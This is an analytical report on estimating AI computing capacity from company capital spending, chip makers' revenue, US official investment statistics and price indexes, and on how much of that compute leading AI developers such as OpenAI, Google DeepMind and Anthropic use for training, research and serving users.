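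In-house chips cost less per H100e than Nvidia's, but they raise the growth rate only if buyers shift towards them. Google's spending on TPUs rose from a little over $7 billion in 2024 to about $12 billion in 2025, roughly as fast as its rivals' spending on Nvidia chips. Amazon's Trainium2 did add to growth. If Amazon had bought all 1.4 million of these chips in 2025, they would have cost $5.6 billion and provided about 940,000 H100e. The same money would have bought about 350,000 H100e of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The difference is roughly 4% of the compute sold that year, so Trainium2 accounts for at most a fifth of the gap.

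Nvidia's new generation of chips explains far more of the gap. Blackwell brought in only about a ninth of Nvidia's AI hardware revenue in fiscal 2025. The Decoder reported, using Epoch AI's data, that by January 2026 one Blackwell model, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than 10%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100 equivalents in 2025 as in 2024. Since revenue rose by 70%, each dollar must have bought about 1.7 times as much compute as in 2024. Using 1.7 instead of the historical 1.3 gives growth of 2.9 times, which is more than enough to close the gap.

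The prediction of 2.2 was too low mainly because 30% is an average over many years, while chips improve in steps. The gain is much larger than 30% in a year when buyers move to a new generation of chips, and smaller in the years between. The compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and Epoch AI suggests that signs of a further slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

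Timing probably mattered much less. A constant delay before installation matters only when growth is uneven, and the hyperscalers' capex grew quite steadily from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. Even at 78%, the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval, the rule predicts only 2.3 times as much new compute. A shorter delay could have added to the growth in installed chips. Microsoft says it nearly halved the time it needed to put new GPUs into service in its largest regions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, though only part of that period falls in 2025. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying that the company had for several years been short of space and power rather than chips.

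This reconciliation isn't an independent check on the estimate of 2.7, because an error in Epoch AI's price for Blackwell would change both the compute sold and the apparent improvement in price-performance. Jensen Huang gave a higher count of Blackwell chips than Epoch AI did, which suggests that any such error more likely made the improvement look too small.

### From $416 billion of capex to chip sales

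The same figures allow a rough comparison of what the four companies spent in 2025 with what chip makers sold them. The next table uses Google's 60% for servers and applies Microsoft's "roughly half" from one quarter to the whole year. For AWS and Meta, it assumes 50% to 60%.

| Item | 2025, billions |
|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies | $416 |
| Less Amazon's assets outside AWS | $38 |
| Less buildings, power equipment and other long-lived assets | $163–180 |
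| **Servers and other short-lived assets** | **$198–215** |
| Of which Nvidia chips and networking | about $100 |
| Google's TPUs | $12–13 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | up to $6 |
| Other parts of AI servers, at 38% of the items above | about $45 |
| Remainder | $35–52 |

The remainder has to cover AMD's AI chips, most of which Meta and Microsoft buy, as well as ordinary servers, storage and the replacement of old equipment. That is plausible for companies that ran huge data centres before the AI boom. The estimate of $45 billion for other server parts is probably too high, because Nvidia's revenue already includes some complete systems and some networking equipment that Google counts with its data centres. In addition, Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, and server makers still held some of the chips it had sold.

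AI chips and Nvidia's networking equipment thus account for about 28% of the four companies' capex. Treating all $416 billion as spending on chips would overstate the compute the companies bought by a factor of about 3.5.

Chip makers' sales also include about $96 billion that Nvidia earned from customers other than the four companies. About $15 billion of this came from Oracle, which accounted for 7–8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and about $29 billion came from sovereign AI. The other $52 billion came from smaller cloud companies, xAI, Chinese customers and others. As a measure of spending on AI chips, the four companies' capex includes spending on other things and omits what other buyers spend on the chips. These two errors partly offset each other in the total, but the extent may vary from year to year.

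### Guidance as an early signal

Chip makers' revenue is the better measure of compute that buyers have already acquired, because it excludes buildings and warehouses and includes every customer. Capital spending is more useful for estimating future compute. Google's announcement on 4 February 2026 that it would spend $175–185 billion that year came months before most of the chips could appear in a supplier's revenue.

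The companies' early guidance for 2026 was too low, but by less than market-research forecasts from the same period. Amazon, Google and Meta have raised the midpoint of their combined guidance by 11% since the start of the year, from $505 billion to $560 billion. Gartner raised its 2026 forecast for data-centre systems by 35% between February and October. Google raised its guidance twice, to $180–190 billion in the spring (FactSet, 2026) and to $195–205 billion by July.

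Guidance given late in the year is more accurate but still has errors. CIO Dive reported that Google had raised its 2025 forecast to $93 billion, and the company spent $91.4 billion. Microsoft spent 16% more than the $30 billion it had indicated for the quarter to September 2025. It forecast over $50 billion for the same quarter of 2026, but Fitzgerald's total for the four companies leaves about $45 billion for Microsoft.

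An analyst also needs to know why a forecast has changed. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance twice. It did so in July because it reclassified leases, which has no effect on compute. In October it cut another $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so some compute will arrive later.

The growth rule can turn spending guidance into a compute forecast. At the start of 2026, company guidance and Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft added up to about $640 billion, 54% more than spending in 2025. If price-performance improves by 30–49%, new compute would grow by a factor of 2.0 to 2.3. October's guidance raises the factor to 2.3–2.6, close to the recent rate of about 2.5 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The agreement may not last, since higher memory prices raise capex without adding compute.

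A shift in spending toward Google could have the opposite effect, because its TPUs provide far more H100e per dollar than Nvidia's chips. Google accounts for about a third of the planned increase in the four companies' capex in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly as much as Google received in the first ten months of 2025. In-house chips accounted for little of the growth in 2025 but could account for much more of it in 2026.

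The companies have so far said only that their capex will rise "significantly" or "meaningfully" in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be growth of about 37%, roughly half this year's rate, and would imply 1.8 to 2.0 times as much new compute as in 2026.

Spending plans for the following year are also easy to change. Hood said in July 2026 that if demand weakened, Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, because processors have shorter lead times than buildings. She said it could also delay much of its construction. Guidance is therefore most useful for the current year, and analysts should replace it with chip makers' reported revenue as each quarter's accounts come out.

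## US official statistics and the changing price of computing

Company accounts and market-research estimates show how much buyers paid for hardware, but analysts must work out how much of any increase went on higher prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, already attempts this by publishing business investment in computers both in current dollars and adjusted for price changes. The adjusted series would be the better guide to compute if BEA's price index fell as computing became cheaper, but the index rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

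### Current-dollar and price-adjusted investment

Fixed investment, as BEA (2019) defines it, covers the structures, equipment and intellectual property that producers use, including replacements for worn-out or obsolete assets. One category of equipment, computers and peripheral equipment, includes everything from office laptops and printers to racks of AI servers. The private series excludes purchases by households and governments. Buildings and software have their own categories. BEA (2025) introduced figures for investment in data centres after a sharp rise in their construction, but it still counts the servers inside them under computers.

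BEA estimates most computer investment from the supply of machines. It adds imports to shipments from American factories, then subtracts exports and the machines that go to households, governments and inventories. The remainder is its estimate of what businesses bought for their own use.

To remove price changes, BEA divides each amount by a price index that equals 100 in 2017. In the fourth quarter of 2025, investment ran at $325.4 billion a year and the index stood at 104.27:

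$325.4 billion ÷ 1.0427 = $312.0 billion in 2017 dollars

Both amounts are annual rates, four times what businesses spent in the quarter, so comparing them with a company's quarterly accounts requires dividing them by four.

In the next table, the full-year current-dollar amounts come from *Private fixed investment* on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, and the growth rates come from FRED's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*. Dividing the current-dollar amounts by the index in FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* gives the full-year amounts in 2017 dollars.

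| Period | Current dollars, billions | 2017 dollars, billions | Price-adjusted growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $147.2 | $150.5 | 14.5% |
| 2022 | $160.3 | $158.0 | 5.0% |
| 2023 | $149.1 | $146.4 | −7.3% |
| 2024 | $178.7 | $175.0 | 19.5% |
| 2025 | $270.8 | $261.0 | 49.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | $325.4 | $312.0 | 71.7% |
| First quarter of 2026, annual rate | $384.2 | about $359 | 65.4% |

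Investment fell in 2023, even though Nvidia's AI sales rose sharply that year. Most of the category was still ordinary office and data-centre equipment, and spending on that equipment fell by more than spending on AI servers grew. By 2025, spending on AI hardware was large enough to be the main influence on the total.

Current-dollar investment reached $406.4 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, according to FRED. That figure predates BEA's annual revision of 30 September, which covered the accounts from the start of 2021. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) gives price-adjusted growth for the third quarter of 37.4% at an annual rate, or about 8% in the quarter itself. *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year*, Inside the Suits' check of a claim by the US Treasury secretary, calculates growth of 38%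 a year over the first three quarters of 2026. Both figures use BEA's first estimate for the third quarter. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of higher investment.

Price-adjusted investment in computers has therefore grown more slowly in 2026 than in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, when it rose by 72%. These figures do not measure the growth in American compute, because the price adjustment takes little account of how much faster AI chips have become.

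### How statisticians adjust prices for quality

A price index should compare the same product at two dates, but computer makers keep replacing their products with better ones. Statisticians handle this in several ways, and the results differ widely for fast-changing hardware.

Suppose a company sold two AI chips last year, one rated at 0.5 H100e for $15,000 and one rated at 1 H100e for $25,000. This year it sells the second chip for $24,000 and a new one, rated at 2.5 H100e, for $40,000. Nearly all customers move from the second chip to the new one, and total spending doubles.

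The simplest index follows the average price, which rises by 60%. A matched-model index compares only chips on sale in both years, so it leaves out the new chip and falls by 4%. Another method subtracts the cost of the better components. If these cost $5,000, the index compares $35,000 with $25,000 and rises by 40%.

A hedonic index estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. Last year's two prices fit a simple rule:

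price = $5,000 + $20,000 × H100e

Under that rule, the new chip would have cost $55,000 last year. It now costs $40,000, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 27%. The price per H100e has fallen by 36%, from $25,000 to $16,000. This fall is larger because it includes the lower price per unit of speed that faster chips already had last year.

| Method | Price change | Growth factor for the quantity bought |
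|---|---|---|
| Average price | +60% | 1.25 |
| Component cost | +40% | 1.43 |
| Matched model | −4% | 2.08 |
| Hedonic | −27% | 2.75 |
| Price per H100e | −36% | 3.13 |

The same doubling of spending can therefore represent anything from 25% more hardware to three times as much. Real hedonic indexes use many products and several characteristics, such as memory and the speed of links between chips, so they suit AI hardware better than a count of H100e does. But they need many comparable prices. There are few models of AI chip, their prices are often secret, and a new generation tends to be faster than anything in the previous year's data. The $55,000 in the example is extrapolated well beyond the two chips used to derive the rule.

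US agencies use different methods to adjust prices for quality in different products. Since 2003, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used the prices of components to adjust for quality in personal computers in the consumer price index. This works reasonably well when a better machine costs more to build. It would miss most of the improvement in a chip that is several times faster but made from only slightly more expensive materials.

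### AI accelerators in the official index

When a business buys a server, the AI accelerators inside are part of the computer. BEA's published investment index covers computers and peripherals as a whole, so it doesn't show how the price of AI servers has changed.

The price index rose by 6% from 2021 to 2025, which suggests that AI chips' gains in speed have had little effect on it. If the price-performance of AI chips improved by 30% a year, their price per unit of computing fell by 65% over the same four years. Either AI servers have little weight in the index or its quality adjustment captures little of their gains in speed.

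Counterpoint Research's *US inflation numbers show impact of memory shortage on PC prices* reports that the recent rise in consumer computer prices is only the second year-on-year increase in 15 years, after one at the height of the pandemic. BEA's index for businesses rose in 2023, 2024 and 2025, when consumer computer prices were flat or falling. Businesses buy different machines, but differences in how the indexes adjust for quality could also explain part of the gap.

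A better index could change the official growth rate considerably. Suppose AI servers made up half of business spending on computers in 2025, and their price per unit of computing fell by a third while the prices of other computers rose by 1.6%. The combined index would have fallen by about 16%, and price-adjusted investment would have grown by roughly 80% instead of 49%.

Economists have begun to measure AI hardware this way. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes estimates in which US AI capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew by more than 200% a year, much faster than spending. The same work also adjusts for better algorithms, which have cut the computing needed for a given level of AI performance by about two thirds a year. That adjustment doesn't belong in a price index for hardware, though it may suit one for AI services. Forecasters usually treat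 compute and algorithms as separate causes of AI progress, so a hardware index that included both would lead them to count the algorithms twice.

### Servers that cloud companies build themselves

The current-dollar series has a separate problem, which David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel described in a note for the Federal Reserve (2017). Large cloud companies had begun to design servers and assemble them from parts. When a company buys a finished server, statisticians record an investment. When it buys processors, memory and circuit boards, they may treat these as materials that the company uses up in its business. The finished server should still count as what statisticians call own-account investment, but they have no sale to observe.

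The three economists were suspicious because capital spending by the cloud companies in their sample rose from $12.3 billion in 2007 to $51.6 billion in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve, while official investment in computers barely moved, from $95.4 billion to $99.5 billion.

These series don't have to move together, as the note acknowledges. The companies' spending included buildings and data centres abroad. Other businesses also needed fewer servers of their own once they could rent them. If a cloud company buys one server that it keeps busy, and its customers stop buying three that would have sat idle, investment falls even if it is measured perfectly. The gap is consistent with servers missing from the official statistics, but it can't be used to work out how many.

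The UN Statistics Division has published an expert paper that calls this investment hard to measure and treats the issue as a general one for national accounts. There is little sign that the US has since corrected for it. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists better price indexes for investment advice, legal services and consumer software, but nothing for business computers or self-built servers. The series BEA published in July 2026 is still nearly flat between 2007 and 2016, so any correction to those years must have been small.

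The problem may still be smaller for AI servers. Cloud companies now buy many of their servers fully assembled, often from manufacturers in Asia, and a complete server imported into the US counts as a computer regardless of who designed it. The growth in 2025 is consistent with this. Official computer investment rose by $92 billion, while the four largest cloud companies spent an estimated $198–215 billion worldwide on servers and other short-lived assets. If that was the same share of their capex as in 2024, excluding Amazon's retail assets, their spending on such hardware rose by $82–89 billion.

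The official series therefore grew by about as much as these companies' hardware purchases, whereas in 2007–2016 it had captured almost none of the rise in cloud spending. The comparison is rough, because some of the four companies' servers went abroad and other American businesses also bought more computers. But such a large official increase would be unlikely if BEA were missing most AI servers.

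### What import data add

The United States imports most of its AI hardware, so trade figures give an early view of purchases. They come out monthly, before the quarterly investment figures, and include semiconductors as well as finished computers. The investment series may miss chips that an American company imports to assemble into its own servers, but the trade data include them.

However, imports are a poor independent check on investment. BEA attributed the increase in equipment investment in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to computers and, in a release quoted in Inside the Suits, described its estimate as "based primarily on data for imports". If customs records put a shipment in the wrong category, the import and investment figures will both be wrong in the same direction.

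They also differ in timing, because a server can sit in a warehouse after it arrives. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that equipment investment rose and that inventories also rose, led by wholesalers and manufacturers. The release doesn't report how much of those inventories is AI hardware, but an analyst who treated every imported machine as installed would count those still in storage too early.

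Adding up imports of chips and computers can also give the wrong total, because a chip that enters the country, goes to Mexico for assembly and returns inside a server is imported twice. Revisions can move the two categories in opposite directions. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that BEA's second estimate for the third quarter lowered real imports of semiconductors but raised the sum of semiconductors and computers.

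GDP growth is a bad measure of hardware purchases because a country can add a great deal of compute through imports with almost no direct effect on its GDP. GDP excludes goods produced abroad, so imports are subtracted when it is calculated. If a cloud company imports a $3 million rack of servers, investment rises by $3 million, imports rise by $3 million and GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser shows that the two effects were about equal in the third quarter of 2026.

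### Measured price-performance

Direct measurements of hardware give very different results from BEA's price index. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be able to train large models on a single campus and, when it first ran, have at least 1% of the leading system's performance. Its growth rates come from 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran.

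The performance of these leading systems, measured in 16-bit FLOP/s, grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Price-performance therefore improved by about 32% a year.

The number of chips in a leading system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, while the cost per chip, including the rest of the server, rose by about 19% a year. A price index that tracked the cost of one AI chip with its server would therefore have shown rapid inflation, even though the cost of a unit of computing was falling by 24% a year.

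The costs are in 2025 dollars, so the result needs adjusting before it is applied to a spending series in current dollars. If general inflation averaged 4% a year, the improvement per current dollar was about 27% a year. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The owners of the fastest systems bought the best chips available, so the chips in those systems improved more quickly than AI chips in general, whose 16-bit performance rose by 38% a year.

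The next table compares this result with the other estimates. The price changes are for a fixed amount of computing, except in the first row.

| Measure | Period | Growth factor for capacity per dollar | Price change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA's index for business computers | 2025 | Not measured | +1.6% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.32 | −24% |
| Epoch AI, historical trend for AI chips | Long-run average | 1.3 | −23% |
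| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | −33% |
| Nvidia's chips, implied by sales | 2025 | 1.7 | −41% |

The agreement between the second and third rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the supercomputer study took its chip prices and specifications largely from Epoch AI's hardware data. The faster rates in the last two rows reflect the switch to Blackwell chips. These rates also cover only chips, whereas the supercomputer costs include complete servers and networking, whose prices have fallen more slowly.

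To forecast AI compute, a forecaster should start with current-dollar spending and apply one of these measured rates. Starting with BEA's price-adjusted series and then adding 30% for better chips would mix two price corrections. The resulting error would have been under 2% in 2025 but would be larger in 2026.

### Memory and rental prices in 2026

Memory prices more than doubled in the year to October 2026, and the average price of ordinary servers rose by 33.5% in the year to the second quarter. BEA's index rose much less. It increased by 5.0% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to FRED, with most of the increase in the last three months of that period. A related index, FRED's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)*, rose at an annual rate of 13.9% in early 2026, after falling at a rate of 2.4% the quarter before.

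None of these figures isolates the price of an unchanged AI server, and memory makes up a different share of an ordinary server's cost. An analyst can estimate the effect on an AI chip from its parts. The H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, which adds an estimated $4,000 to its price. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would pay its suppliers about $1,000 for that memory, or $16 a gigabyte. At that rate, the 192 gigabytes in a Blackwell B200 would cost Nvidia about $3,100.

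If that cost doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra $3,100, the price of a $39,000 chip would rise by 8%. If Nvidia kept its percentage margin, the price would rise by about $12,400, or 32%. Nvidia forecasts a lower gross margin in early 2027, which suggests that it may not raise the price by the full 32%. A 15% price increase for unchanged AI hardware is a reasonable middle assumption, though long-term memory contracts could have delayed part of the increase.

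The share of spending growth that went on higher prices then depends on how fast spending grew. If spending rises by a fraction g and the price of unchanged hardware by a fraction π, the share is:

(1 + g) ÷ g × π ÷ (1 + π)

IDC reports that revenue from accelerated servers grew by about 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The four largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending by about 75% in 2026, and their server purchases may grow at a similar rate.

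| Price rise for unchanged hardware | Share of growth lost if spending rises 50% | Share lost if spending rises 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in BEA's index | 14% | 11% |
| 15%, middle assumption | 39% | 30% |
| 33.5%, as for ordinary servers | 75% | 59% |

About a third of the growth in spending on AI hardware in 2026 probably bought no extra computing. Accelerated-server revenue in the second quarter was about $38 billion higher than a year earlier. If prices rose 15%, about $15 billion of that growth came from higher prices. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it depends on how much of the increase in memory prices Nvidia and the server makers passed on.

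Buyers still got more compute per dollar than in 2025 if chips improved at their usual rate. With spending up 50% and chips 30% better, new compute would have grown by a factor of 1.95 at constant prices. A price rise of 15% reduces that to 1.70. With the same price rise but no improvement in chips, the factor would be 1.30.

Rental prices rose too. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 and suggested that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the likely cause. If rental prices had fallen with the cost of computing, at 23% a year, they would have been about 10% lower by May. Actual prices were therefore about 44% above that trend.

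Rents for computing hardware can differ greatly from what the hardware costs. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Even if the Colossus 2 part were as large as Colossus 1, the maximum rent would be $25,000 per H100e a year, about what an H100 costs to buy. The rent also covers electricity and the building, and Epoch AI thinks it may include a large premium.

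Higher GPU rents also make developers' bills a less accurate measure of the compute they use. If a developer's bill triples while rents rise by 30%, the developer gets only about 2.3 times as many GPU-hours. Hardware spending may rise later too, because buyers will pay more for each new chip when rents are higher.

### Why shortages make spending misleading

How much compute an extra dollar buys depends on whether manufacturers can produce more. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If spending grows only because demand rises, and the elasticity is ε, increased quantity accounts for a fraction ε ÷ (1 + ε) of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and higher prices account for the rest.

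If demand pushes spending up by 50%, buyers get 36% more hardware when the supply elasticity is 3, 22% more when it is 1, and only 8% more when it is 0.25 because factories are almost full. If supply can't grow at all, the whole increase goes to the sellers of chips and memory.

New memory factories take years to build, so supply responds much less to a sudden rise in demand than to a lasting one. Spending therefore tracks compute least closely during a rush to buy, when spending grows fastest and forecasters are most likely to raise their projections.

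The error reverses when new factories open and prices fall. If the 15% price increase disappeared within a year and spending stayed flat, buyers would get 15% more hardware for the same money, before counting any improvement in chips. An analyst who treated spending as a measure of compute would first overestimate the growth in compute and then see a slowdown that wasn't happening. The analyst could catch both errors by tracking the price of the same server or chip each quarter, if they can find out what large buyers actually pay.

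## How much of the world's AI hardware AI developers use

Even a perfect count of the world's AI chips would overstate the compute used to develop new models, because companies also use these chips to choose advertisements, rank social-media posts and run models that other firms have published. The developers of the most capable models probably use less than half of the total, and their share is changing.

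By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), of which 12 to 16 million were running. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the capacity that was running, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives newer figures for each developer.

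| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip purchases and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
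| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centres |

These estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the compute in operation if 16 million H100e were running. If a longer delay between sale and use meant that only 12 million were running, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running too. The five developers' total would then be about 5.6 million, or 47%, rather than the 51% found by dividing 6.1 million by 12 million.

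Ownership figures can't replace these estimates of use. Epoch AI found that five large companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, but OpenAI, probably the largest user among developers, owned almost none. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used roughly a third as much.

### Chips sold but not yet running

Epoch AI assumes that chips begin operating 1.5 to 6 months after their sale is recorded, though it has little direct evidence for this beyond CoreWeave's statements.

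The delay between the sale of AI hardware and its use varies. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received the machines, so sales overstated running compute by more than usual. Such a gap can't keep growing, because buyers will eventually stop paying for chips they can't install.

When sales are growing fast, applying one average delay to every chip underestimates how many are running. Epoch AI's documentation describes an extreme case in which a third of chips start work at once and the rest wait a year. If the stock of sold chips triples in a year to 20 million H100e, 11.1 million are running, which is a third of the 20 million plus two thirds of the 6.7 million sold by a year earlier. The average delay is eight months, but applying eight months to every chip gives only 9.6 million.

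### How OpenAI's power capacity becomes a number of chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total compute over several years, and it did so in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power to compute, Epoch AI uses the power that each chip draws with its share of the server, plus about 14% for other computing equipment:

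H100: 1,275 watts × 1.14 = 1,453 watts, which gives 688 H100e per megawatt

GB200: 1,833 watts × 1.14 = 2,090 watts, which gives 1,211 H100e per megawatt

Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matches what Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. By the end of 2025, that mix was about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, which provides 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,900 megawatts supports 1.8 million H100e. The full model, which also accounts for older A100s and uncertainty about the power figures, gives 1.74 million.

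The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI's gigawatt figures include. Epoch AI thinks they most likely cover only computing equipment. If they also cover cooling and other losses in the building, OpenAI may have had just over 1 million H100e.

OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check that doesn't depend on the power figures. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending rose steadily, it was running at about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. That price is plausible, because long-term contracts signed in mid-2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60 and older ones cost more.

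The two methods differ much more on growth. The estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 is 384,000 H100e based on the power figures and 506,000 based on the bill. This means its compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power figures and 3.2-fold according to the bill, while the world's stock roughly tripled. If 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, OpenAI's share rose from about 7% to 11% on the power figures, but only from 9.5% to 10% on the bill. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a date rather than a whole year. That is a good reason, but the evidence that OpenAI's share rose quickly in 2025 is still weaker than the evidence for how large it is.

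### The other four developers

The estimate for DeepMind depends mostly on guesses. Google owned 4.98 million H100e, of which Epoch AI thinks 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

4.98 million × 69% × 46% = 1.58 million H100e

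SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone took about 40% of Google's compute. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement, because together they would leave only about 10% for running consumer products and everything else outside the cloud business.

Meta also uses its AI chips for recommendation systems, which are large AI models that choose the posts and advertisements people see. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, but Meta publishes no figure.

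The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. The estimate became more credible in 2026, when Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Those amount to about 670,000 H100e, not counting its Nvidia chips and TPUs.

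Anthropic's growth is less certain. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic's compute rose 5.7-fold in 2025, but the 2024 figure comes from the company's bill and the 2025 figure from the memo. The bill grew 2.7-fold.

The developers' totals also cover different things. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to offer its models to their own customers, and this makes up roughly a tenth of its total. OpenAI's total leaves out the compute that Microsoft used to offer OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

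### Training runs, experiments and users

AI developers use compute for the final training runs that produce their released models, the experiments that precede those runs, and serving users. Epoch AI used press reports based on documents for investors to estimate how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024.

| OpenAI's category | 2024, billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $3.0 | 44% |
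| Research | $2.0 | 29% |
| Serving users | $1.8 | 26% |

The research figure depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread the cost over two years. OpenAI reported $1 billion after spreading it over "multiple years". If OpenAI used three years, research cost $3 billion in total rather than $2 billion.

OpenAI's "training" category must contain much more than final runs. Its largest model of the period was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give:

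63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = about $390 million

That is 8% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on training and research combined. If every input is at the top of its range, the run cost $1.2 billion. OpenAI's other releases add about $0.5 billion at the top of their ranges, assuming chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed and cost $3 an hour. Even with these high estimates, final runs took a third of the $5 billion. Most of the rest paid for experiments, including smaller runs to test a design before the final run.

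It is unclear whether this holds for smaller developers. A company that copies methods from the leaders should need fewer experiments. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax fitted this expectation but Z.ai did not.

Final training runs can be small even at a company with gigawatts of capacity. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said that the main training stage of Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. For a company with 2 gigawatts, that is less than a tenth of its capacity during those months and under 2% of what it could use in a year. Patel estimated that a typical developer uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for serving users.

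Different forecasts therefore need different parts of the total:

| Question | Compute that matters |
|---|---|
| How much electricity will AI chips use? | All running chips, whoever uses them |
| How many models will pass the EU's threshold? | Individual training runs |
| How fast can developers test new ideas? | Experiments |
| How many AI agents can work at once? | Serving, including by cloud companies and users of open models |

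The way a developer divides its compute between serving users and research and development (R&D, which here includes training) can change quickly. R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. Combined with the year-end totals from the power figures, these shares imply that OpenAI's R&D compute grew from about 280,000 to 870,000 H100e, or 3.1-fold, while its serving compute grew more than eightfold. Its total compute grew faster than the world's stock, but its R&D compute grew at about the same rate as that stock. Anthropic put a larger share into R&D in 2025, spending $4.1 billion on it and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI.

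Patel expects developers to move compute back towards R&D. As they earn more from each megawatt used for serving models, they can use a smaller share of their capacity to pay for the rest, and he thinks they would rather build better models than distribute profits. He called this a minority view. His evidence is indirect. Anthropic kept adding compute in mid-2026 after its revenue had stopped accelerating, but a fall in prices or a delay in releasing a model could produce the same pattern.

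### The 2018 argument about room to grow

AI developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total only until they use most of that total. This limit was also an issue in 2018, when the largest training runs used a tiny part of the world's hardware.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. The hardware for such a run cost "single digit millions of dollars". OpenAI estimated that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware and concluded that absolute limits were still "far away".

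OpenAI gave no source for the trillion dollars. It is close to IDC's $1,075 billion for 2015, which includes phones and network equipment that nobody could use to train a model. Gartner's figure for data-centre systems in that year was $170 billion. The difference matters little, because spending that grows tenfold a year would reach a limit six times lower only nine months sooner. Even the higher limit seems closer than "far away" suggests, because if hardware prices had stayed the same, a $5 million run growing tenfold a year would have cost $1 trillion after a little over five years.

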